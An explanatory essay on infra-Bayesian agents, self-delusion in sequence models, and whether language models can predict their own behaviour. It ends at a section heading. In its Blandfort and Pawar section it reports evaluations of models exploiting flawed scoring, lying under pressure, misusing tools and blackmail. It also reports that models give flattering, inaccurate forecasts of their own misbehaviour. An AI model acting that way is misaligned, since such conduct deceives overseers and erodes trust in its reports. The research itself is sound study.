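Suppose an agent can play a game with a reward of 0.7 or one with a reward of 0.4. It assigns 95% probability to the hypothesis that the games work normally and 5% to the hypothesis that anything could happen, including a meteor killing it. The worst case under the second hypothesis is 0 for both games, so the agent compares 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 with 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38 and plays the first game. A hypothesis under which the agent's actions make no difference adds the same amount to the value of every policy,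 so it doesn't affect the comparison.

The possibility of a meteor still affects the agent's choice of policy if the agent can do something useful when the meteor comes. Suppose saying goodbye is worth 0.1 in that case. If the meteor is a separate hypothesis with a weight of 5%, this adds only 0.005 to a policy's value, so the agent says goodbye only if doing so barely reduces what it gets in the normal case. But if a single hypothesis allows both the normal games and the meteor, the worst case is always the meteor, and the agent spends its time on goodbyes.

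How cautious the agent is depends on whether its designer treats a danger as a separate hypothesis with a weight or as one possibility within a hypothesis. Kosoy's principle is to assume the worst only about what the agent can't learn. She defends this rule on the grounds that if the true environment belongs to the set, the agent's expected utility is at least the worst case it planned for. Planning for the best case would guarantee nothing. This is a good reason to use the rule within a hypothesis, but the agent still depends on its prior, because the rule doesn't determine which hypotheses the designer should include or how to weight them.

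### Experiments with a learning agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports the first working version of such an agent, for problems in which each decision stands alone. The agent considers a finite list of policies, including randomized ones, and follows the one with the best worst-case value. Most of the experiments use a *two-armed bandit*, a repeated choice between two slot machines ("arms") with unknown odds. When its set contained only one distribution, the agent behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent in four such problems.

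In the next experiment, one arm gave a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change at every step, perhaps to the agent's disadvantage, so the agent could not rely on past results. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed it an average of at least 0.4. At worst it lost 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per step compared with the better arm, while an agent that always chose the first arm could lose 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The Bayesian agents were a weak comparison, because each was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. As the paper acknowledges, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

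The paper's version of Newcomb's problem has $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the other. The predictor responds to the agent's probability *p* of one-boxing. If its accuracy is α, it forecasts one-boxing with probability *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α), so the agent's expected payoff is

10 · [*p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − *p*)

This rises with *p* when α is above 0.55 and falls when α is below it, so the agent one-boxed in the first case and two-boxed in the second. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. It also used this method to choose the best policy in versions of Death in Damascus, where some of the value-based learners that Bell and colleagues studied can't settle on it.

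The most informative experiment adds a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the 0.7 arm also has some chance of giving a penalty of 1,000, and in a "safe" world it doesn't. The infra-Bayesian agent had Knightian uncertainty about whether its world was risky and an ordinary prior about which arm was which. The baselines were a Bayesian agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward ("greedy") and one that uses Thompson sampling. Regret here is the expected reward lost compared with the best policy for the true world.

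| Actual chance of a risky world | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
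| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesian agents that were almost certain they were safe when they weren't. It did only as well as a greedy Bayesian agent with an accurate prior, and in mostly safe worlds its median regret was about 100 times higher.

This advantage appears only when the Bayesian agents' prior is very wrong. The reported regrets imply that each pull of the trapped arm loses 9.6 on average in a risky world and gains 0.4 in a safe one. A greedy Bayesian that knows which arm is which therefore avoids that arm if it gives the risky world a probability above 0.4/(0.4 + 9.6), or 4%. The table has no Bayesian with a prior between 1% and 99%, but one with a prior of 20% would probably have been about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent.

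The result in safe worlds is also an example of a spurious counterfactual. The agent's worst-case value for the better arm is far too low there, and because it avoids that arm, it gets almost no evidence that the arm is safe. Its regret of 39.6 equals the loss from pulling the worse arm 99 times. The same caution avoids catastrophes in risky worlds, but in safe worlds the agent would keep losing reward for as long as it played. The paper notes that regret still grows in proportion to time. It also leaves multi-step decisions to future work, so the experiments don't cover an agent that has to plan around its own later choices.

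## Sequence models that take their own outputs as evidence

Many AI systems predict their own actions even though nobody designed them to. A *sequence model* learns to predict how a record continues. A language model, for example, assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. A sequence model can also be trained to predict both actions and observations, using records such as a driver's moves and what the road looked like after each one.

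During training, someone else produced the record, so the model's probabilities forecast another party's behavior. To make the model write or act, a program draws the next item at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the record, and runs the model again on the longer record. The forecast is now also a policy. It can't be wrong about the model's own next output, because an output that the model gives a 70% probability has exactly a 70% chance of coming up. Every such forecast is a fixed point, like Bob's confidence before he leaps across the chasm.

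A problem can arise at the next step because the record now contains the model's own output, and the model may infer the same things from it as it would from an expert's.

### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a small example to show what goes wrong. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that include which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

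Let θ be the box with the prize and *a* the box that the expert opens. Then P(θ = 1) = P(θ = 2) = 1/2, and P(a | θ) is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. If the model sees the expert open box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

This is correct, since the expert would only have opened box 1 if the prize was there.

Now the model takes the expert's place. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, draws one at random, and gets box 1. If it conditions on this action, the calculation is the same as before, so it assigns probability 1 to finding the prize there. It would do the same after drawing box 2, but its real chance of finding the prize is 1/2 in either case. Ortega and colleagues call this error a *self-delusion*.

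The model avoids the mistake if it treats its action as an intervention, which cuts the action off from its usual causes. A random draw picks box 1 with probability 1/2 wherever the prize is, so

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

If it then opens the box and finds a frog, it can conclude that the prize is in the other one. The general rule is to learn from the effects of one's acts and not from the acts themselves. In the formula for updating on an action *a* and an observation *o*, this means leaving out one factor:

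- Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)
- Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Whether the rule applies depends on what the model's choice causes. If opening a box made the prize appear in it, the model would be right to be certain the prize was there. The rule also assumes that the model's choice is independent of the hidden fact. That holds for a random draw between two boxes, but not in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where an agent that never learned from its own acts would ignore good evidence about its twin.

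### Sampling a hypothesis and acting on it

The idea that a model should not treat its own outputs as evidence is older than modern language models. Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, describe a statistician who fits a model to data and uses it to simulate more. She would never add the simulated data to the real data and refit the model, since the simulation only reflects what she already believed. But if the source of the data sees her simulation and responds to it, she should learn from the response while taking the simulation as given.

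Their remedy, the *Bayesian control rule*, applies this to an agent that doesn't know which task it faces. It has a list of possible tasks, with a weight and a suitable policy for each. At every step it does the following:

1. It draws one of the tasks at random according to the weights.
2. It takes the action that the policy for that task recommends.
3. It updates the weights on the observation that follows, but not on its own action.

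This rule is a form of Thompson sampling, which people had often used simply because it worked well. Ortega and Braun derive it from the principle that actions are interventions. In a longer paper, *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008), they point out that their problem differs from the usual one of finding the Bayes-optimal way to act, although the rule can approximate it.

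Ortega and colleagues test the difference on a choice among five slot machines. The best machine pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that imitates this expert starts with a 20% probability that any given machine is best. Suppose it happens to play machine 3. Its probability that machine 3 is the best then becomes:

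| | Machine 3 pays out | Machine 3 pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The model conditions on its action | 82% | 33% |
| The model treats its action as an intervention | 43% | 8% |

A model that conditions on its action becomes more confident that machine 3 is the best after playing it, even if it wins nothing. The expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best one, while a failure is only three times as likely if it isn't, so the model's choice raises its confidence more than the failure lowers it. In two of three twenty-round runs, the conditioning model mostly played a wrong machine. The model that treated its actions as interventions had found the best machine by the end of all three.

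The delusion would be smaller if the expert were more erratic or the results more informative. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) makes the general point that conditioning does the most harm when the expert is deterministic and the environment is noisy, and hardly any when most of the evidence comes from the environment.

Ortega and colleagues also describe a training method that removes the problem. The model predicts the expert's next action and then samples its own. The expert then reveals what they would have done, which is used to correct the prediction, but the record continues from the model's action. The expert must therefore be available throughout training. Recorded demonstrations aren't enough, because they don't contain what would have followed an action the expert didn't take. Ortega and colleagues left open how to train from recordings alone.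 *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) has the sequence model sample future outcomes instead of an expert's actions.

### Retraining a model on its own actions

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which someone asks a language model who wrote a research paper. The model lacks this information and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. In its training text, people who name an author usually have some reason to. So once the name is in its context, the model may continue as if Maxwell were the author.

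They also found a related fault, which they call *predictor-policy incoherence*, in which the model is wrong about who will be acting later. In their example game, a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever they pick afterward. Any other sequence loses.

Suppose a model learns from players who pick at random, and someone then asks it to act like a player who wins. Half of the random players start with a diamond and a quarter of those go on to win, which is 1/8 of all players. The other half start with a heart and half of those win, which is 1/4 of all players. So

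P(diamond first | win) = (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3

The model therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. But it would be sure to win if it started with a diamond, because the only players who win after one diamond are those who pick two more. The model usually avoids the best opening because the players it learned from usually lost after choosing it. Self-AIXI makes a similar mistake when it stays out of the water because it doubts that it would swim.

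Retraining the model on its own winning games corrects this. In the model's own games, a diamond opening always wins and a heart opening wins half the time. The probability of a diamond therefore rises from 1/3 to 1/2 after one round of retraining, then to 2/3, then to 4/5, approaching 1. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process leads to an optimal policy in any finite game of this kind, as long as the original players sometimes tried every action. They also show that retraining removes self-delusion, because the actions in the new records are independent of what the expert knew.

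The experiments support this only in part. In one, a small model learned to open a 15-switch padlock from experts who knew the code. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five varied. After setting those five, the model was far too confident that the lock would open. Retraining on its own attempts made its confidence much more accurate, cutting a measure of this error from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate hardly changed (16.3% before and 17.1% after).

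In the other experiment, a model learned from every possible game of tic-tac-toe and then played to win against random opponents. With a win worth 1 and a draw 0.5, its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of retraining. Measured incoherence was about the same at the end as at the start, though in theory it only has to disappear eventually. Douglas and colleagues left full-scale language models to later work.

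### Language models that read their own answers

In later tests, language models' earlier outputs affected what the models did next, but not always as the theory of self-delusion would predict.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, gave them advice that supposedly came from another model, and let them answer again. In half the cases, the model could see its first answer. Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden but only 13.1% when it was visible. Seeing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it contained no new information.

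Although this effect resembles self-delusion, it disappeared in another experiment when the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size. A system that mistook its own guess for an expert's answer should also have given some weight to another model's answer. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model has a specific tendency to stay consistent with itself. It wasn't simply copying the visible answer, since on an easy task it usually corrected a wrong answer that they had substituted for its own.

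Mistakes can also build up over a long task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes *self-conditioning*, in which a model makes more errors after seeing its earlier errors. Showing the model only its most recent steps helped, but asking it to check its own work didn't fully solve the problem. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), self-conditioning occurs regardless of model size but disappears when the model reasons at length before each answer. One possible explanation, as in the card game, is that the model takes a record full of errors as evidence of a careless author and continues it as that author would.

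*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found behavior closer to that in the slot machine runs. Models tended to repeat the most common action in their history, even when that history showed that another action earned higher rewards. Reinforcement learning reduced this tendency but did not eliminate it.

The most recent of these tests, *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026), inserted a "yes" or "no" as a model's answer to one question and measured how this changed its answer to another. For example, the first question might be "Is chess a sport?" and the second "Is chess a game?" The test covered 3,600 pairs of questions and 22 models. In every model, removing a single shared direction from the internal activations eliminated at least 83% of the effect.

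But a "yes" didn't always make another "yes" more likely. In one model, it did so for only 12% of the pairs under instructions to answer as a survey respondent, and for 81% under instructions to be a helpful assistant. So the models reliably register that they have given an answer, but how this affects their next answer depends on their training and instructions. Armstrong wrote the first answers himself, so an answer chosen by the model might have a different effect.

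### Lower entropy on their own text

These experiments leave open whether a model responds differently to text it produced itself (*on-policy text*) than to similar text from another source. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied this by measuring how sure models were of the next token. Their measure was *entropy*:

H = −Σ p · log p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. Entropy is 0 if one token is certain, about 0.7 nats if two tokens are equally likely, and about 2.3 nats if ten are.

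Developers train a language model to predict text, which produces a *base model*, and then turn it into an assistant through further training, called *post-training*. Asvin G. and Lindsey report that the entropy of post-trained models is three to four times lower on their own text than on other text. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, the median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages.

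Chat replies may just be easier to predict than web pages, so a fairer comparison used only answers written by models. Five post-trained models answered the same 20 questions, and each model then read all the answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers, which rules out the explanation that one model writes more predictable text than the others. The base version of Llama had almost the same entropy on Llama's answers as on those of other models.

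In this comparison, the effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion, where entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on a model's own text. The three-to-four-fold figure therefore reflects differences in format and content as well as self-recognition.

The researchers traced how the effect develops using saved versions of OLMo 3, a model with 32 billion parameters:

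| Stage of training | Entropy on its own text, compared with other models' text |
|---|---|
| Base model | About the same |
| Supervised fine-tuning, on examples of good replies | Lower, but only where the text appears as the assistant's reply |
| Preference training, on pairs of better and worse replies | Lower in every format |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | Lower still in every format |

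The effect appears before the model has been trained on any of its own outputs, since the first two kinds of post-training used text from elsewhere. Asvin G. and Lindsey found this surprising and don't have a full explanation. This timing also means that recognizing one's own text differs from the correction that Douglas and colleagues studied, which comes from seeing the results of one's own actions.

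### A signal of surprise

Part of the explanation is how surprising each token is. A token's *surprise* is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it beforehand. When a model samples its own text, the average surprise equals the entropy, so a token is more surprising than expected if its surprise S is above H. Asvin G. and Lindsey added tokens of varying surprise to a fixed text and measured the entropy H′ of the next prediction. The results roughly fit a straight line:

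(H′ − H) / H ≈ α · (S − H) / H + β

The model became less sure of what came next after surprising tokens and more sure after unsurprising ones. The slope of this relationship, α, was similar for the base and post-trained models. The constant β was close to zero for the base model, and for the post-trained model on web text. In a chat, β was strongly negative for the post-trained model, so it became more certain even after tokens that were exactly as surprising as expected.

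Pushing the model's internal activations toward the pattern for high surprise raised the entropy of its output, and pushing them toward the pattern for low surprise reduced it. The model also had an internal representation of entropy, but changing that had almost no effect. So the surprise signal helps cause the changes in output entropy rather than just accompanying them.

This is a weaker kind of recognition than knowing "I wrote this". Because a model's own text contains few surprises for it, a mechanism that responds to surprise could produce much of the difference without representing authorship. Asvin G. and Lindsey think models may also recognize their own style or compare the text with what they had intended to write, but they haven't established how the recognition works.

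When a model becomes more certain of its next word after reading its own text, that certainty can be justified, because the model really is more likely to produce that word. But its certainty doesn't change facts about the world, such as where a prize is. A low-entropy answer can therefore accurately forecast what the model will write and still be wrong about the world.

### Settling a reply before writing it

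Asvin G. and Lindsey also looked at how early a model's topic is fixed. They gave Llama eight open-ended prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 replies to each. On all eight prompts, the post-trained model wrote about the same topic much more often than the base model.

They then started the model's reply with words like "Haggis is". The post-trained model's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher when the prompt had left the choice of food open than when it had asked about haggis. The base model showed the reverse pattern, perhaps because the opening words narrowed what could follow.

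More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which the model had to judge whether someone else had written the start of its reply. The researchers replaced its stored internal record of the open-ended prompt with the record of a prompt that named a topic. For all eight prompts, this swap could make the model wrongly report that someone else had written the start. The model therefore seems to store an intended topic while reading the prompt and later compare its reply with that topic. This comparison didn't use the surprise signal, so a model's reports about its own text and the drop in its entropy come from different mechanisms.

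None of this shows that the model chose the topic in the sense that matters to decision theory. Entropy measures how predictable an output is and doesn't reveal what made it predictable. A loaded die, for example, also has low entropy before anyone rolls it. The model may have a strong default for each prompt, and the experiments don't show that it compared haggis with pizza or estimated the consequences of picking either.

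Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, come closer to observing a decision. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b navigate a small maze, reasoning in writing before each move. They interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to pick a direction. Across 1,276 decisions, the average probability of the move it eventually made was 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through.

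When the model stated a decision in its written reasoning, its preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. The pattern was nearly the same at points before the model had mentioned any candidate move, so it wasn't just repeating a move it had already written down. This resembles Joyce's description of deliberation, in which confidence about what one will do grows as the decision forms. But a forced answer shows what the model would do if it had to stop there, and the model may not be using any forecast of its own move.

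The text a model has already written strongly influences its choice. When Okcu and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from a different decision, the model's forced choice tended to follow the substituted reasoning.

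## How well language models predict their own behavior

Okcu and colleagues found out which choice a model was leaning toward by interrupting it and making it act. Asking the model what it will do would often be easier. Developers can't test a model in every situation that will arise after release, so they want to predict reliably whether it would, for example, lie under pressure or misuse a tool.

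Research on what models can report about themselves covers three abilities:

- forecasting the output to a particular prompt ("Would your answer to this be an even number?")
- describing general tendencies ("How often do you give up a correct answer when a user disagrees?")
- detecting current internal states ("Do you notice anything unusual in your processing?")

Noticing a disturbance in its own processing isn't self-prediction, because a model might do that and still be unable to predict what it will do next. A model might also predict itself fairly well without introspection, because its training text describes how AI assistants usually behave. Many of the experiments therefore test whether models have *privileged access*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes this as access to internal information that outsiders can't reliably recover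 from a model's behavior alone.

### Predicting the answer to one prompt

In 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues released the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what a language model knows about itself and its circumstances. The same year, in *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues designed a test of whether a model's knowledge of itself comes from inside the model.

Binder and colleagues asked models about properties of answers they hadn't given yet. For example, a model might see the words "Near the summits of Mount" and have to name the second character of what it would write next. If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers asked for a property rather than the answer itself because a model could produce the answer by ignoring the question and continuing the sentence.

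The main experiment had three steps:

1. They fine-tuned (further trained) a model on 30,000 questions of this kind, with correct answers taken from its own behavior.
2. They fine-tuned a different model on the same kind and number of examples of the first model's behavior.
3. They asked both to predict the first model on tasks that neither had trained on.

If the first model relied only on the examples, it should have had no consistent advantage. But it did:

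| Model to predict | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Since the advantage appears in both directions, it can't be due to one model being more capable. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behavior didn't remove the advantage, because its accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2%. GPT-4 also predicted itself better than other models predicted it, but GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 percentage points. Without the special training, models did about as well as they would by always guessing the most common answer.

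Two further results are harder to explain by memorized examples. The training used only each model's most likely answer, but Llama also learned roughly how likely its other answers were. On a task about completing lists of animals, its average error in predicting these probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points, while GPT-4o, after training on Llama's behavior, still had an error of 21.3. Binder and colleagues also took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it to imitate Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, without any questions about its own behavior. Where its behavior changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time.

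Binder and colleagues suggest that the models use *self-simulation*: they work out internally what they would answer, then compute the property of that answer. This would explain why the models failed on long outputs. They did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the main character's name in a story they would write, or the sentiment of a movie review.

Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change Llama's answer, a question that matters more in practice. Llama's predictions were 74.5% accurate, and GPT-4o's were 76.5% accurate. The training did not consistently help on most of the Situational Awareness Dataset.

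### Similar models and outside observers

One objection to this design is that GPT-4o may predict Llama badly because it has different habits that fine-tuning doesn't remove. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore tested whether a model predicts its own behavior better than a nearly identical model can.

Song and colleagues tested 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral families. They compared the probabilities each model gave to two sentences or two possible next words with its answer when asked which was better. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model, such as the same model trained from a different random start. They found no such advantage. A model's answers matched another model's probabilities more closely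 when the two were more similar, and being the same model added nothing beyond that.

This comparison is stricter than Binder's, but it uses a different question. A model can judge which of two sentences is better English without reporting its own probabilities. The models also weren't trained to predict their own behavior. So the result doesn't show that Binder's models lacked privileged access, but it does show that an advantage over a very different model is weak evidence of such access.

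Later studies have produced conflicting results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about their own behavior. Each model judged claims about itself no better than the other model did after training on the same claims. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behavior helped others predict that behavior more than outside models' explanations did, even when the outside models were stronger. Some of this advantage may come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but it also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering. The outside models came from other families, so the objection about similarity also applies here.

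### Describing general tendencies

Binder and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with a prompt can run the model on it to see what it does. A description of how the model tends to behave would be more useful, because it would also cover situations nobody has tested. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) carried out the largest test of such descriptions in *Strangers to Themselves*.

Their nine evaluations measured demographic bias, factual accuracy, giving in to a user's wrong correction, exploiting a flawed scoring system, misusing tools under pressure, lying under pressure, breaking an airline's policy, handing customers to a human, and harmful acts such as blackmail. Six of their twelve entries were small or medium-sized models: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3.7 Plus. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro,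 each entered once with reasoning off and once with low reasoning.

Every evaluation has several *conditions*. In the evaluation about wrong corrections, each condition is an exam subject, and the model's rate is how often it abandons a correct answer after the user insists on another. The model predicts its rate in each condition. Its score is the correlation between predicted and actual rates, which is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. So a model scores well only if it can predict in which subjects it is more likely to give in. If a model predicts the same rate for every condition, Blandfort and Pawar give it a score of 0.

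They then asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" and compared several other ways of making the forecast:

| Source of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from the same description | +0.16 |
| The model about itself, from its measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
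| Claude Sonnet 4 about the model, from the same rates | +0.28 |
| The model about itself, from the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from the exact test questions | +0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, from the exact test questions | +0.35 |
| Average of other models' measured behavior | +0.53 |

More information helped, but asking the model about itself didn't. The generic question did just as well, as the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error. That is surprising if the model knows anything particular about itself.

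The +0.35 for other models' answers is weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging many forecasts tends to cancel their errors. A fairer check uses only each model's answers about itself, which had a correlation of +0.27 with its own behavior and +0.25 with that of other models.

These results would be trivial if all the models behaved alike. They nearly did on factual accuracy, where only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to a model. On the airline policy evaluation, the figure was about 97%, and the models still predicted themselves poorly. But they saw only the start of each long interaction, so they may have failed because the rest was hard to predict.

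After Blandfort and Pawar controlled for the average behavior of the other models, predictions from the exact questions still had a correlation of +0.12 with behavior, mostly in the evaluations of demographic bias and wrong corrections. This could reflect a little self-knowledge or just a better reading of the questions, so the results don't show that the models know nothing about themselves.

### A flattering answer

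Models predicted better results when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the rates they predicted for themselves were on average 15 percentage points lower, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact questions. On factual accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory than the correlations.

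The reasoning behind the answers suggests how the bias arises. When asked how frequently it would give in, a model often states a policy ("I would not") and predicts exactly 0%. The same model may estimate a substantial rate for a typical AI assistant, based on the tendency of such assistants to defer to confident users. Like the guest in Liu and Price's story, the model answers a forecasting question by making a decision. The guest's decision made his forecast true, but the model's decision does not determine how it behaves when someone tests it in later conversations.

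Among the models studied, larger ones were not detectably better at describing themselves. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation for plain self-reports was 0.02 higher for the three frontier models than for the smaller ones. The 95% confidence interval, −0.12 to +0.17, is too wide to rule out a modest improvement. With the exact questions, the average correlation was +0.36 for the frontier models and +0.32 for the smaller ones. Turning reasoning on improved predictions from the exact questions for two of the three frontier models, but it also improved their predictions about AI agents in general.

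### Training that moves its own target

Perhaps models describe themselves badly because nobody has trained them to do it well. Blandfort and Pawar therefore fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behavior.

The behavior to be predicted was how much a model favors the answer "yes". In some of the yes-or-no questions, "yes" means that the model would do something, and in others it means that it wouldn't. If a model responds only to the content, its answers should indicate a given behavior equally often in both versions. The gap between the two rates measures how much the model favors "yes". This gap varies so much between models that knowing it for other models hardly helps predict it for a given one.

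During training, the model saw a few example questions and had to state how many out of 100 similar ones it would answer with "yes". The correct number came from its record. Blandfort and Pawar then tested it on 40 new categories of question and measured its behavior again:

| Model | Correlation with its own behavior before training | Correlation with its new behavior after training | Correlation with its old behavior after training | Change in the gap |
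|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models predicted their own behavior better after training, but the training also changed that behavior. Qwen is the clearest case, because its predictions after training matched its old behavior better than its new behavior. Llama's behavior changed the most, and Blandfort and Pawar say that the trained model partly describes its old behavior. Their figures don't fully support this, since Llama's predictions matched its new behavior better.

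Training can't easily change what a model reports about itself without also changing what it does, because both depend on the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). An accurate self-description has to match the model's behavior after that training, which makes this a fixed-point problem like the swimmer's.

Blandfort and Pawar write one round of training as

G(M) = finetune(M₀, behavior(M))

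where M₀ is the original model and M is the model whose record supplies the correct answers. In the first round, M is M₀. This produces a new model, M₁, that has learned to describe M₀. A second round would go back to M₀ and train it on the record of M₁, and so on. The aim is a model M* for which G(M*) behaves just as M* does. A model that has learned the record of M* would then be describing itself correctly.

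A made-up example with a single number shows what the rounds have to achieve. Suppose a model trained on a record with a "yes" rate of *x* learns to report *x*, but says "yes" at a rate of f(*x*) = 0.4 + 0.25*x*. The original model says "yes" 80% of the time.

| Round | Rate the model reports | Its actual rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 2 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 3 | 55% | 53.75% | 1.25 points |

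The rates approach 53.3%, where the report is accurate. This works because a change in the record changes the behavior by only a quarter as much. If the behavior changed by more than the record did, more rounds would make the report less accurate. For example, with f(*x*) = 1.5 − 1.25*x*, the actual rates would be 50%, 87.5% and then 41%, moving further each time from 66.7%, the only rate at which the report would be accurate. Each round also starts again from M₀, because if it started from the latest model, the training itself might keep shifting the behavior.

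Blandfort and Pawar ran only one round of training, so their experiment doesn't show whether repeated training would converge in a real model. Gemma came close to a fixed point in that round because its behavior barely changed.

Even a fixed point wouldn't prove that the model had learned much about itself, since it could also get there by becoming easier to predict. For example, a model that always answers "yes" only has to learn to report 100%. The evaluation of demographic bias showed some sign of this. After training, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behavior rose by 0.41, but the correlation between other models' average behavior and Gemma's also rose by 0.12, because Gemma had become more typical. Only the remaining 0.29 looks like self-knowledge.

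### Two kinds of self-prediction

The gains from training on behavioral records were also narrow. They appeared in only some evaluations and mostly didn't carry over to predictions from the exact test questions.

Blandfort and Pawar found an even sharper contrast when they trained models to predict their own answers to single prompts, as Binder and colleagues had done. On new prompts, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and Qwen3 30B's rose from 34.2% to 70.2%. But the correlation between the models' general self-descriptions and their behavior barely changed for Llama (+0.18 to +0.19) and rose only from +0.13 to +0.20 for Qwen. Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4 Flash also got better at predicting their answers to single prompts but improved little or not at all at describing their general tendencies.

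Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis to explain this. When a model reads a prompt, its internal activity already contains information about the answer it is about to give, so training only has to connect that information to the model's report of its answer. A tendency, however, is a fact about what the model does across many prompts. It follows from the weights, but the model may not represent it anywhere while processing any single prompt. If it doesn't, training can do little more than teach the model a list of facts about itself. Blandfort and Pawar suggest looking for a model's rates in its internal activity.

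If they are right, their result doesn't conflict with Binder's, because a model can have privileged access to its next short answer and still have only secondhand knowledge of its own character.

### Detecting an internal state

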